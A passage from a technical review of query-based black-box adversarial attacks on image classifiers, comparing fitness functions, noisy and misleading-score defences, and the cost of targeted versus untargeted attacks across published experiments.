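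Holding more candidates doesn't remove this problem. The highest of 25 readings from equally good candidates is still about 0.1 too high on average, so an attacker who selects the top scorer often selects a candidate whose score chance has inflated. In differential evolution, an inflated stored score protects only its own candidate from replacement, and the rest of the population can keep improving. In a particle swarm, an inflated global best pulls every particle towards it.

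As published, GenAttack scores every member of the population in each generation, including the elite carried over from the previous one, so a lucky reading from a randomised classifier lasts only one generation. A single-candidate attacker could get the same protection by scoring its current candidate again, but this would take half its queries if it tests one variation at a time, compared with a sixth for GenAttack with a population of six.

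Averaging protects the attacker from noisy scores more directly, because independent errors partly cancel. But NES also divides the difference between two opposite candidates' scores by 2σ, so with σ at 0.001, an error of 0.01 in that difference becomes an error of 5 in the estimated slope. To compensate, an attacker would need to spread the candidates further apart or average many more of them.

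Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack against a randomised defence that drops about half the pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest, so the same image gets different scores each time it is submitted. To compensate, they queried each candidate 32 times and averaged the fitness, which cuts the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of about 5.7. One generation of six candidates then takes 192 queries.

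Alzantot and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier returned the target label three times in a row. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.15, GenAttack succeeded against the defended network on 70% of images. Each candidate took 32 queries, so the median was 5,888 × 32, or 188,416 queries, compared with 804 on the undefended network at the tighter limit of 0.05. The median of 188,416 exceeds the 100,000-query cap they state for all their CIFAR-10 experiments, probably because the cap counted each candidate's 32 queries as one.

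The experiment doesn't show that the population helped, because Alzantot and colleagues didn't run a single-candidate attack with the same 32 repetitions. The defence also cuts the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images from 80% to 40% unless its owner retrains it.

Requiring three successes in a row excludes many lucky results but doesn't guarantee a reliable adversarial example. An image that gets the target label half the time passes with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. If the attacker tests ten such images during the search, there is a 74% chance that at least one passes, even though it will still get the target label only half the time afterward.

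Zeng and colleagues use a weaker confirmation rule, keeping an attack if the model answers incorrectly at least twice in up to three evaluations of the same image and question. They report that fewer than 2% of answers flipped on unmodified images, or fewer than 5% for questions that ask for a box. If an ineffective manipulation produces a wrong answer 2% of the time, independently on each query, it passes the rule about 0.1% of the time. Over 20 such manipulations, the chance of a false success is about 2%, compared with 33% if one wrong answer were enough. But errors may cluster on ambiguous images, and a manipulation that works on only half of queries still has a 50% chance of passing.

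Repetition doesn't help if a defender alters the scores consistently. In the Dashed Line Defense of Fu and colleagues, the label stays the same but the reported loss is misleading. The loss is again the margin with its sign reversed, computed here from raw scores. The defender divides the possible losses into intervals of length τ, which is 6 in the main experiments. Within the first interval above zero, the defender reports one of two values:

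$$L_{\text{high}} = 1.8 + 0.7L, \qquad L_{\text{low}} = 1.8 - 0.3L.$$

The interval consists of narrow bands that alternate between two formulas. The attacker can't tell which formula produced a given answer. Under the lower formula, a better candidate gets a worse reported loss.

With the published settings, a greedy attacker who tries four variations in turn might see the following:

| Candidate | True loss | Reported loss | Attacker's decision |
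|---|---|---|---|
| Starting candidate | 4.1 | 4.67 | |
| Variation A | 4.0 | 0.60 | keep |
| Variation B | 2.8 | 0.96 | reject |
| Variation C | 1.0 | 2.50 | reject |
| Variation D | 5.0 | 0.30 | keep |

The attacker rejects B and C, which are much closer to success, and ends up with D, which is worse than the starting candidate. Querying any of these images again returns the same score. A genetic algorithm that held all five would also rank D first, so keeping a population does not prevent this mistake if selection uses the reported score.

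Fu and colleagues tested the defence with Square Attack at the earlier settings of 2,500 queries and a limit of 0.05. WideResNet-50 still classified 72.3% of images correctly, up from 1.6% without the defence. They then added simulated annealing to the attack, so that it sometimes accepted a worse candidate, but less often as the search went on. This cut accuracy under the defence to 60.9%. Against the undefended network, however, the same change made the attack much weaker, leaving accuracy at 58.1% instead of 1.6%. An attacker would therefore want to know whether the scores are misleading before giving up the strict rule.

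An averaging attack could, in principle, overcome the defence. If half the candidates fall under each formula, the average reported loss rises by 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.2, for each unit of true loss. The average still moves in the correct direction, but the signal is a fifth as strong. It is also noisy, because near a true loss of 3 the two formulas' outputs differ by about 3. The attacker would need roughly 450 pairs of queries to reduce the random error to the size of the effect of a true difference of 0.5. A single comparison would therefore take 900 queries, more than a third of the budget. Fu and colleagues tested no population attack, so it is unknown whether one could do better in practice.

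## Scores and success tests for targeted and untargeted attacks

Even when a classifier returns undistorted scores, the attacker must reduce them to one number to rank candidates. The simplest choice is the probability of a single class, raising the target class's in a targeted attack or lowering the true class's in an untargeted one. The margin is the difference between that class's score and the highest score among the other classes, so its sign always agrees with the success test, but neither choice is best for every attack.

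### The formulas

Let p_k be the probability of class k and z_k its logit, with t for the target and y for the true label. If higher fitness is better, the one-probability functions are

$$F_{\text{targeted}} = p_t, \qquad F_{\text{untargeted}} = -p_y.$$

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, belongs to the same family. For a class c it is

$$-\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

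The attacker lowers the cross-entropy loss for the target class or raises it for the true class. Taking a logarithm doesn't change the order of the candidates, so cross-entropy ranks them the same way as the probability itself. As with GenAttack's log-odds, the logarithm matters only when the acceptance rule uses the size of the differences between scores.

The margins for the two goals are

$$M_{\text{targeted}} = f_t - \max_{k \neq t} f_k, \qquad M_{\text{untargeted}} = \max_{k \neq y} f_k - f_y.$$

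The scores f can be probabilities or logits. The margin has the same sign either way, but the ranking of candidates may differ.

### When the fittest candidate fails and a weaker one succeeds

A one-probability fitness can rank a failure above a success, whichever goal the attacker has.

| Goal | Candidate | Probabilities | One-probability fitness | Margin | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | A | target 0.40, others 0.45 and 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.05 | no |
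| Targeted | B | target 0.35, others 0.33 and 0.32 | 0.35 | +0.02 | yes |
| Untargeted | C | true class 0.30, five others at 0.14 | −0.30 | −0.16 | no |
| Untargeted | D | true class 0.45, one other at 0.55 | −0.45 | +0.10 | yes |

The one-probability fitness ranks A above B because the target class is more probable in A, even though another class is still more probable than the target there. As in the earlier one-pixel example, it ranks C above D because the true class is less probable in C, even though it is still the most probable class there.

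Ranking by margin avoids this mistake because the margin is positive exactly when a member succeeds. If any member of the population has succeeded, the member with the highest margin has too.

The GenAttack algorithm, as Alzantot and colleagues published it, checks only the elite (the fittest member) for success, so it can miss a successful member elsewhere in the population. A margin fitness would prevent this, because the elite would succeed whenever any member did.

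The problem also arises in attacks that keep only one candidate. The algorithm in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) accepts a variation if it lowers the loss, and then checks whether the accepted image is adversarial. For untargeted attacks, the paper uses the margin as the loss. The algorithm then misses no successes, because a successful variation of an unsuccessful image always has a lower margin. For targeted attacks, the paper uses cross-entropy. If the current image were A, the algorithm as printed would reject candidate B without checking its label.

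The remedy takes no additional queries, because each query returns all the scores and the attacker can check every candidate's label as it arrives. But this only catches successes that the search happens to produce. A search that lowers p_y still ranks C above a candidate with the true class at 0.50 and one rival at 0.49, even though that candidate is much closer to success.

### What one probability can prove

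A target class with a probability above 0.5 always ranks first, but it can also rank first with much less. If the other classes share the remainder evenly, any probability above 1/K is enough, where K is the number of classes. A target below 1/K can't rank first, because the K probabilities sum to 1 and so at least one other class must have 1/K or more.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to the true class. While p_y is above 0.5, the true class ranks first, so an error requires it to fall to 0.5 or lower. If p_y is below 1/K, the other K − 1 classes share more than 1 − 1/K. Their average probability is then more than

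$$\frac{1 - 1/K}{K - 1} = \frac{1}{K},$$

so at least one of them beats the true class.

| Probability | If the class is the target | If the class is the true one |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | certain success | certain failure |
| Between 1/K and 1/2 | depends on the other classes | depends on the other classes |
| Below 1/K | certain failure | certain success |

The middle band runs from 10% to 50% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and from 0.1% to 50% on ImageNet, which has a thousand. Within this band, a threshold on one class's probability cannot replace checking the predicted label.

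With two classes, the band disappears. The untargeted margin in probabilities is then 1 − 2p_y, so it ranks candidates exactly as −p_y does. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) reports that the cross-entropy and margin gradients also differ only by a positive factor in this case, so an attack that uses only the gradient's sign takes the same steps with either loss. In ten runs on a quantum support vector machine, both losses cut its macro-F1 score (an accuracy measure that weights the classes equally) to 0.033.

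The one-pixel attack's two early-stopping thresholds fail in different ways. In a targeted attack, the search stops when the target class's probability exceeds 50%. This rule never stops a search before it succeeds, but it can let the search continue long after success. Candidate B already succeeds with a target probability of 35%, yet the search would continue until some candidate exceeded 50% or it reached the generation limit.

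Su and colleagues' results for the original CIFAR-10 images suggest that this happened. For VGG16, the winning class had an average probability of 49.34% after successful attacks, so some of those attacks must have ended below 50%. If the same threshold applied there, those searches never met it, and each used its full budget of about 15,000 queries.

The untargeted threshold on ImageNet, a true class below 5%, can stop a search too soon or too late. Stopping too soon is probably rare, though guaranteeing success would need a threshold of 0.1%. Stopping too late probably wastes more. If the true class is at 20% and another class is at 23%, the attack has already succeeded, but the search continues. Successful attacks on AlexNet took an average of 25,600 queries, or 64 generations of 400 candidates, but Su and colleagues don't report when each image was first misclassified. The winning class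 had an average probability of only 22.91%. They attribute this to a fitness function that only lowers the true class's probability, and expect other functions to give different results.

### Following one rival or pressing on all of them

An untargeted attack succeeds when any wrong class scores higher than the true class, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the target class scores higher than every other class. The argument for using the margin as the attack's score is therefore strongest in untargeted attacks, and the argument for cross-entropy is strongest in targeted ones.

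The derivatives of cross-entropy give the value of a small change in each logit. When the attacker raises the loss for the true class, they are

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_y} = -(1 - p_y), \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq y).$$

A score based only on the true class's probability gives the attacker credit for raising the logit of any wrong class, in proportion to that class's current probability. If the true class has probability 0.60, the leading wrong class 0.05 and the other 998 classes 0.35 in total, the leading wrong class gets only an eighth of the credit for raising wrong classes. A margin computed from logits gives it all of that credit.

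When an attacker lowers the true class's probability without committing to a replacement, the lost probability spreads over many classes. The search may then push the image towards one wrong class and later drift towards another, wasting the earlier queries. Tariolle and Yger (2026) call this class drift in *Opportunistic Target Selection*.

In a targeted attack, the cross-entropy score improves when the attacker raises the target class's logit or lowers that of any rival class, and lowering a rival's logit helps in proportion to that rival's probability. Working against all the rivals at once makes sense here, because every one of them has to end up below the target. A logit margin improves only when the target gains on the rival with the highest logit.

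Andriushchenko and colleagues switched from the targeted margin to cross-entropy because they found that the margin used queries less efficiently, particularly on ImageNet. They suggest that the highest-scoring non-target class keeps changing between steps, and that the changes to the image then tend to cancel out. They don't give figures comparing the two losses.

For example, suppose a classifier has four classes, with the target's logit at 2.0 and the other three at 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8. An attacker could make either of the changes below.

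| Image | Target's probability | Margin in logits | Margin in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting image | 0.0180 | −3.0 | −0.34 |
| Second and third rivals fall by 1.0 | 0.0296 | −3.0 | −0.56 |
| First rival falls by 0.1, third rises by 0.1 | 0.0180 | −2.9 | −0.31 |

The first change helps the target class gain on two rival classes. A test based on cross-entropy accepts it, but the logit margin doesn't improve because the leading rival's logit hasn't changed. With the second change, the target gains on one rival and loses as much to another. A test based on the logit margin accepts this change, although the target's probability hardly changes.

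Under a strict acceptance rule, steps can't cancel completely because each must improve the margin. But a step that gains on the first rival can lose ground against the second and third, which the attacker has to recover later. This is a plausible form of the explanation Andriushchenko and colleagues offer, though they didn't test it separately.

The margin in probabilities does even worse on the first change. When the two weaker rivals fall, most of their probability goes to the leader, so the gap between the leader and the target widens. An attacker who sees only probabilities can avoid this by taking logarithms:

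$$\log p_t - \log p_k = z_t - z_k.$$

Subtracting the logarithms of two class probabilities cancels the sum over all classes and leaves the exact difference in logits. An attack that works with probabilities can therefore use a margin loss, unless the classifier rounds its probabilities or hides some of them. Tariolle and Yger go too far when they argue that a margin loss needs the logits themselves and so can't replace their method in such attacks.

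If the classifier returns only its top class and that class's score, an untargeted attacker can still track the true class's probability, p_y, because the true class stays on top until the attack succeeds. The attacker can't compute the margin, which requires a second score. A targeted attacker can't track the target class's probability, p_t, because the classifier doesn't return it until the target becomes the top class.

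Much of the literature uses the margin for untargeted attacks and cross-entropy for targeted ones. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) and *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) both do this, as do Roith and colleagues for their population methods.

*You Only Query Once* (2021) is an exception. Its targeted loss is the difference between two cross-entropies, one for another class r and one for the target:

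$$(-\log p_r) - (-\log p_t) = z_t - z_r.$$

If r is the strongest class other than the target, this difference is the targeted margin. But the paper uses the true label for r when the attacker knows it, and then a positive difference does not guarantee success. For example, if the target scores 0.30, the true class 0.20 and a third class 0.50, the difference is positive, but the attack has failed because the third class scores highest.

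Fu and colleagues leave the same gap in a footnote on targeted attacks, where they replace the strongest wrong class in their loss with the target. The loss then compares the target only with the true class. Their experiments are all untargeted, so this doesn't affect their results.

Cross-entropy also rewards increases in the target's logit less as the target's probability p_t rises. The loss falls at a rate of 1 − p_t as the logit increases, which is only 0.01 when p_t reaches 0.99. This weakness matters more in other kinds of attack, such as targeted attacks prepared on one network and used on another, where a larger margin on the first network helps. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) studies these attacks and found that, from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, a loss that kept raising the target's logit succeeded much more often than cross-entropy. A query attacker who stops at the first success will often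 stop long before p_t gets near 0.99, and an acceptance rule based on ranks isn't affected even if the attack continues.

### Experiments that compare the losses

Few black-box experiments vary only the loss. The clearest recent one, by Tariolle and Yger, uses Square Attack, which keeps a single candidate. They ran untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and a 15,000-query budget, once with cross-entropy and once with the logit margin.

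They also tested their own method, which starts with cross-entropy on the true class as its score. Early in the search, the attacker picks the most probable wrong class and tries to raise its probability from then on, but still counts any wrong label as a success. For comparison, they ran a version that aimed from the start at the class an ordinary untargeted attack had eventually reached, which a real attacker couldn't know in advance.

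| What the attacker follows | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class only (cross-entropy) | 85.0% | 2,601 | 335 |
| Margin | 98.7% | 1,453 | 366 |
| True class, then the leading wrong class | 98.0% | 1,791 | 756 |
| Wrong class known in advance | 99.0% | 1,865 | 640 |

The margin raised the success rate by nearly 14 percentage points. Its median query count is slightly higher, probably because the medians cover only successful attacks and the additional successes were on difficult images. Tariolle and Yger give this explanation for their own method's higher median.

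Their method tracks one probability at a time, so it can still rank candidates wrongly, but it closed almost the whole gap. In this experiment, most of the margin's advantage therefore seems to come from aiming at a wrong class, and less from matching the success test exactly.

The target class has to be promising. With a budget of 10,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded 53% of the time when it aimed at a random wrong class, compared with 81% when it used plain cross-entropy. Switching to a target class after five queries rather than 500 made no significant difference.

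The size of the gap between the losses is less certain than it appears in the table. Tariolle and Yger describe a set of 100 images, but 98.7% of 100 isn't a whole number. That percentage fits 74 out of 75, and the statistical test for the margin attacks covers 74 cases. The margin attacks may therefore have used fewer images than the others, and possibly easier ones.

The benefit of aiming at a wrong class also depends on the network. On AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, Square Attack with cross-entropy already succeeded on every image, so aiming at a wrong class couldn't improve the success rate. It made no significant difference on two adversarially trained networks. Tariolle and Yger examined one of these, a ResNet-50, more closely and found that for most images the attack either succeeded within 100 queries or never did. They also expect less drift with fewer classes, though they tested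 only ImageNet.

For population attacks, the closest equivalent is Meunier and colleagues' comparison of cross-entropy and the margin using full-matrix CMA-ES. Switching to the margin cut the mean number of queries by about a fifth but barely changed the median or the failure rate. CMA-ES already fooled almost every image with cross-entropy, which left little room for improvement.

One-pixel attacks on the original CIFAR-10 images show no sign that drift is a serious problem with ten classes. Su and colleagues' direct attacks, which presumably lowered the true class's score as on ImageNet, succeeded slightly more often than their nine targeted attacks combined (35.20% against 32.00% for Network in Network, and 31.40% against 30.33% for VGG16).

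Targeting each wrong class in turn therefore gave no advantage, even though the nine searches together could use more than three times as many queries. However, the two sets of attacks used different numbers of images (500 and 300), and neither used the margin.

The fitness function can matter a good deal in a population search. Nesmachnow and Toutouh produced more fooling images with their second function than with their first, which reaches its maximum when all ten classes tie, regardless of which class is intended. But the second function adds two terms at once and isn't the margin either, so the result doesn't show which loss is better.

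The main evidence for using cross-entropy in targeted attacks is an observation by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who published no numbers for it. Roith and colleagues use the margin as the loss for untargeted attacks and cross-entropy for targeted ones. In their ImageNet experiments, CBO loses its lead in targeted attacks. The harder goal is the more likely cause, but the experiments can't rule out the change of loss.

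## How much more a targeted attack costs

Any image that passes the success test for a targeted attack also passes the test for an untargeted attack, so reaching a chosen class can't be easier than causing an arbitrary error. An attacker who wants a particular class may need only a larger query budget, or may also need a different way of choosing candidates.

### Nine searches against one

In the one-pixel experiment on the original CIFAR-10 images, Su and colleagues ran nine targeted searches, one for each wrong class, on each of 300 images, and one direct untargeted search on each of 500 images.

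| Network | Success of one targeted search | At least one of nine succeeded | Direct untargeted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 3.56% | 22.67% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 4.93% | 32.00% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 6.00% | 30.33% | 31.40% |

The last two columns are close. Even the largest gap, 3.2 points for Network in Network, could easily be due to chance with samples of this size. The combined rate may also be slightly too low, because a search aimed at "cat" that produced "dog" counted as a failure.

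The nine targeted searches used far more queries than the direct search to get the same result. For the all-convolutional network, 96 of the 2,700 targeted searches succeeded, spread over 68 images, so a vulnerable image could reach only about 1.4 of the nine classes on average. A failed search uses its full 15,000 queries because it never meets the early-stopping threshold. Failed searches added up to about 130,000 queries per image. The direct search could use at most 40,000, or 15,000 if Su and colleagues gave it the same reduced limits.

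Stopping at the first success would save some of these queries. If only one of the nine classes is reachable and the attacker tries them in random order, an average of four searches fail before one succeeds, and the failed searches use 60,000 queries on average. If two are reachable, they use 35,000 on average.

Which classes an attack can reach depends on the starting class. Su and colleagues found that changing one pixel often turns a cat into a dog but hardly ever into an automobile. For most pairs, the attack works about equally well in both directions, but on the original images ships became airplanes much more often than airplanes became ships. Su and colleagues suggest that images of one class may lie closer to the shared boundary than images of the other. An attacker who knows which pairs are vulnerable can try those classes first, though some one-way pairs differ from network to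 network. Some images are exceptional, such as a dog that one-pixel changes could turn into each of the nine other classes.

### Consensus-based optimisation with a chosen class

The one-pixel experiment used the same search method for both goals. Roith and colleagues ran attacks with consensus-based optimisation (CBO), in which candidates drift towards a weighted average of their positions. Their results suggest that the best method can change with the task.

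In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, CBO performed best, succeeding on every image with a median of 310 queries, compared with 1,786 for NES and 645 for the better of two versions of diagonal CMA-ES. On ImageNet, Roith and colleagues kept the ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 for targeted attacks but raised the budget from 10,000 queries to 100,000. Each cell below gives the failure rate, then the mean and median queries of the successful attacks. The CMA-ES figures again come from Meunier and colleagues.

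| Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1.7%; 10,164; 7,651 | 0.8%; 5,931; 5,305 | 0.1%; 4,662; 4,234 |
| Consensus hopping | 2.1%; 9,978; 7,651 | 1.4%; 6,018; 5,356 | 0.1%; 4,632; 4,234 |
| CBO | 3.5%; 14,478; 7,800 | 0.9%; 6,321; 3,730 | 0.2%; 3,591; 2,239 |
| CMA-ES, diagonal | 6.0%; 6,768; 3,797 | not reported | not reported |
| CMA-ES, full matrix | 0.0%; 6,662; 4,692 | not reported | not reported |

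Roith and colleagues' figures show CBO performing worst only on Inception-v3, and only among the three methods they ran themselves, although they conclude that it performs worst in this setting. On the other two networks CBO has the lowest median query count, and on VGG-16 it also has the lowest mean. Its weakness is that a minority of its searches take very many queries. On Inception-v3, CBO finished quickly more often than NES or hopping, but it needed more queries on the hard images. An attacker might do well to start with CBO and change methods after a few thousand queries, though Roith and colleagues didn't try this.

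If each failure counts as 100,000 queries, the Inception-v3 averages are about 6,700 for full-matrix CMA-ES, 11,700 for NES and 17,500 for CBO. (Roith and colleagues print lower averages over all runs, 10,452 for NES and 16,185 for CBO, so they apparently counted failures as less than the full budget.)

How many times more queries a targeted attack needs than an untargeted one depends heavily on the method. On Inception-v3, the targeted median is 7 times the untargeted median for NES and 65 times for CBO, although the two targeted medians are almost equal. CBO's multiple is larger mainly because its untargeted attack needed so few queries. Its first random candidates often fooled the network, but random candidates rarely hit one chosen class out of a thousand.

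### Why the lead disappears

Together, the untargeted and targeted results suggest that CBO loses its lead gradually as attacks get harder. The table orders the main ℓ∞ attacks by the mean number of queries NES needed.

| Attack | NES, mean queries | CBO, mean queries | CBO as a share of NES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ImageNet, VGG-16 | 729 | 140 | 19% |
| Untargeted, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,044 | 250 | 24% |
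| Untargeted, ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 1,388 | 417 | 30% |
| Targeted, CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1,823 | 494 | 27% |
| Targeted, ImageNet, VGG-16 | 4,662 | 3,591 | 77% |
| Targeted, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5,931 | 6,321 | 107% |
| Targeted, ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 10,164 | 14,478 | 142% |

CBO keeps its advantage in the targeted CIFAR-10 attack, as it does in the untargeted ImageNet attacks, so targeting a chosen class isn't enough to remove it. Switching from a margin loss to cross-entropy isn't enough either, because Roith and colleagues used cross-entropy for targeted attacks on both datasets.

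The number of classes could explain the difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, since ImageNet has a hundred times as many. But Roith and colleagues also changed the images, networks and type of perturbation between the two, so their results don't isolate its effect. The number of classes also can't explain why CBO beats NES on VGG-16 and loses to it on Inception-v3, since both networks have the same thousand classes.

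The number of values to search is another possible explanation. Roith and colleagues varied the resolution of the perturbation, but only for untargeted attacks on 50 images with VGG-16. The number of values can't be the whole explanation, because CBO needed far fewer queries than NES when it searched coarse ImageNet perturbations in untargeted attacks.

A third possible cause is that the population loses its variety. CBO adds less noise as the candidates gather, and a long search gives them more time to gather in a poor place. Roith and colleagues didn't measure the spread of the candidates, but they traced the consensus point during attacks on one image. In the untargeted attack it moved fairly directly, with two directions accounting for 75.2% of the variation in its position, compared with 18.5% for hopping. In the targeted attack it took a less direct path in smaller steps. A population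 that had bunched together would produce small steps, but one image is weak evidence. Roith and colleagues also suggest that averaging pulls candidates away from the edge of the perturbation limit, which might slow progress too.

Roith and colleagues point out that a (1+1) strategy with Cauchy noise, which occasionally takes very large steps, also did well in Meunier and colleagues' untargeted attacks and poorly in their targeted ones. This method has no population, so lost variety can't explain its failure. Difficulty doesn't always hurt CBO, either. One-pixel attacks on ImageNet usually fail, but CBO succeeded about three times as often as NES on Inception-v3.

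### Both goals under the same limits

The CBO experiments allowed ten times as many queries for targeted attacks on ImageNet as for untargeted ones. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) set the same limits for both. Its attack covers parts of the image with thin coloured rectangles called strokes. The attacker adds strokes one at a time, keeping the best of 25 proposals for each, and later tries to replace them with better ones. The paper compares this attack with IMPACT, which evolves irregular patches, and with Patch-RS, a single-candidate random search that moves and recolours one square patch.

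The targeted attacks used 500 ImageNet images, each with a randomly chosen target class. The results below are for a nominal limit of 2% of the image's area and 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries, with failures counted as 10,000.

| Network and goal | STROKE | IMPACT | Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 98.4%; 796 | 96.4%; 1,044 | 93.6%; 1,408 |
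| ResNet-50, targeted | 43.0%; 7,544 | 57.8%; 7,148 | 20.0%; 8,885 |
| VGG-16, untargeted | 100%; 176 | 95.2%; 1,069 | 94.4%; 1,191 |
| VGG-16, targeted | 80.0%; 4,417 | 35.4%; 8,295 | 30.8%; 8,425 |
| ViT-B/16, untargeted | 95.2%; 1,131 | 95.0%; 1,157 | 91.8%; 1,524 |
| ViT-B/16, targeted | 70.8%; 5,684 | 48.2%; 7,552 | 17.8%; 9,057 |

Untargeted success rates are all above 90%, while targeted ones range from 17.8% to 80%. When the goal is a chosen class, the evolutionary attack overtakes STROKE on ResNet-50, but STROKE stays well ahead on the other two networks, so a targeted goal doesn't consistently favour the population-based attack.

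Some targeted attacks failed only because they ran out of queries. On ResNet-50, increasing the limit from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raised IMPACT's targeted success rate from 38.4% to 57.8% and STROKE's from 27.2% to 43.0%. The same increase added only about two percentage points to their untargeted success rates.

Croce and colleagues, who designed Patch-RS, provide better evidence that the search was the obstacle. They allowed targeted attacks a patch of 40 by 40 pixels and 50,000 queries, compared with 20 by 20 pixels and 10,000 queries for untargeted ones. Even so, success on ResNet-50 fell from 79.5% to 55.6%, and the median number of queries, counting failures, rose from 438 to 34,775. With a 40-by-40 patch, an attack with access to the network's gradients reached the target on 94.8% of the images. So a suitable patch existed for almost every image, but Patch-RS often didn't find one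 in 50,000 queries.

If no permitted change produces the target class, more queries can't help, but a looser perturbation limit can. When Su and colleagues let the attacker alter three pixels instead of one on the Kaggle images, targeted success against the all-convolutional network roughly doubled, from 19.82% to 40.57%. Untargeted success rose from 68.71% to 86.53%.

### When the acceptance rule has to change

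*Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Williams and Li, 2023) gives the clearest case of an acceptance rule that works for only one goal. Its attack alters up to 24 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image and tries both to fool the network and to keep the change small. Using two candidates, Williams and Li compared the conventional rule, which gives equal priority to the loss and the size of the change, with their own, which puts success first. They also tested the success-first rule with a single candidate, using a modified Sparse-RS.

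Untargeted and targeted attacks each had a limit of 1,000 queries. The tests used 1,000 images, with five target classes per image. Each cell shows the untargeted success rate, followed by the targeted one.

| Network | Success first, two candidates | Equal standing, two candidates | Success first, one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5%; 86.5% | 87.3%; 9.0% | 90.1%; 84.4% |
| Adversarially trained, first | 84.4%; 44.2% | 82.5%; 8.6% | 83.5%; 44.2% |
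| Adversarially trained, second | 76.9%; 39.1% | 74.0%; 8.8% | 76.1%; 39.1% |

(The captions in the paper seem to swap the two goals for the adversarially trained networks, and the defended and undefended versions of the ordinary one. The table here follows the paper's text.)

The equal-standing rule shows few problems in untargeted attacks, but it fails on more than 90% of attempts when the attacker chooses the target class. This may be because a targeted search needs a longer run of small improvements, and under this rule a candidate can survive because its change is smaller, even if it is further from the target. The number of candidates hardly matters here, since one candidate did about as well as two under the success-first rule.

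With the success-first rule, targeted attacks succeed less often than untargeted ones, and the gap depends mostly on the network. It is five percentage points on the ordinary network but about 40 on the adversarially trained ones. Williams and Li let each attack use all 1,000 queries and don't report when it first succeeded, so their results don't show how many more queries a targeted attack needs.

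Both papers that tested targeted and untargeted attacks under equal limits also changed how the attacker makes variations, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the goal. Williams and Li set mutation to replace 40% of the altered pixels in untargeted attacks and 20% in targeted ones, after trying a range of values. Gupta and colleagues shortened the strokes from 24 pixels to 6 for targeted attacks, so about four times as many fit into the same area. Finer changes make sense when the attacker has to raise the score of one class without raising its rivals' scores.

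### Which class the attacker chooses

The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on the target class. Suppose a network gives the true class a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.06, and the remaining classes share 0.04 equally. The attacker has to overcome a logit gap equal to the difference between the log probabilities of the true class and the target class.

| Target | Starting probability | True class's lead in logits |
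|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.06 | 2.7 |
| Any other class, out of ten | 0.005 | 5.2 |
| Any other class, out of a thousand | 0.00004 | 10.0 |

In this example, the runner-up starts much closer to the top class than the others do. In practice, the remaining classes have unequal probabilities, and the least likely one starts furthest behind. The starting gap is only a guide to difficulty, because it doesn't measure how quickly a permitted change can close it.

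Gupta and colleagues and Croce and colleagues both choose targets at random. A random target is the runner-up class one time in nine on CIFAR-10 but only one time in 999 on ImageNet, so the ImageNet results are for target classes that mostly have little to do with the image. An attacker who would accept the runner-up as the target should expect to need fewer queries than these averages.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker can choose an easy class after the search has begun. Tariolle and Yger's method does this by fixing on the leading wrong class. The same approach could help an attacker who wants any one of the nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10. A short untargeted search would show which class is gaining, and the attacker could try that class first instead of running up to nine full searches.

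In a population attack, different candidates may be moving toward different classes. If the classifier scores one candidate 0.30 for "dog" and another 0.28 for "frog", choosing "dog" as the target can drop the second candidate from near the top of the ranking to the bottom. Rescoring the population takes no new queries if the attacker has stored all the class scores. But the queries that raised "frog" to 0.28 are then largely wasted, so choosing a target before the candidates have moved far apart saves queries.

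## Attacks that continue after the first misclassification

Most of the attacks described so far can stop at the first success, because any change within the perturbation limit is good enough. An attacker who wants the smallest possible change has to keep querying. The aim is then

$$\min_{x'} \lVert x' - x \rVert \quad \text{subject to } x' \text{ passing the success test},$$

and the first success only gives the attacker an image to improve.

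An attack can make most of its queries after the first misclassification. *POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019) used a genetic algorithm that shrinks the change to the image once it has fooled the network. On VGG19, an ImageNet network, the first success took 536 queries on average and the whole attack took 3,786, so about 86% of the queries were used to shrink the change.

### Weighing size against success

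The simplest way to combine the two aims is to add them. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, extended their one-pixel attack to five pixels and minimised

$$F = 0.25\,p_y + 0.75\,C, \qquad C = \frac{R + G + B}{256}.$$

Here p_y is the true class's probability, and R, G and B are the average changes in the red, green and blue values of an altered pixel. Su and colleagues gave the size of these changes more weight than the probability because the changes grew drastically when they gave the probability more weight.

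With these weights, a successful adversarial image can score worse than the unaltered image. The unaltered image has a fitness of at most 0.25, since p_y can't exceed 1 and C is zero. A candidate with C above one third scores worse than that even if it drives p_y to zero. That limit on C is about 28 colour levels per channel. In the main CIFAR-10 runs, the average change was below it, at between 15 and 25 levels.

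The search stops early if some candidate's fitness falls below 0.007, which is much harder to achieve than misclassification. Even with p_y at zero, the candidate must change each channel by less than one level on average. Su and colleagues report that every version of the attack averaged the full 40,000 queries, and they checked for success only after the search had stopped. The attack fooled three CIFAR-10 networks on 61% to 78% of images.

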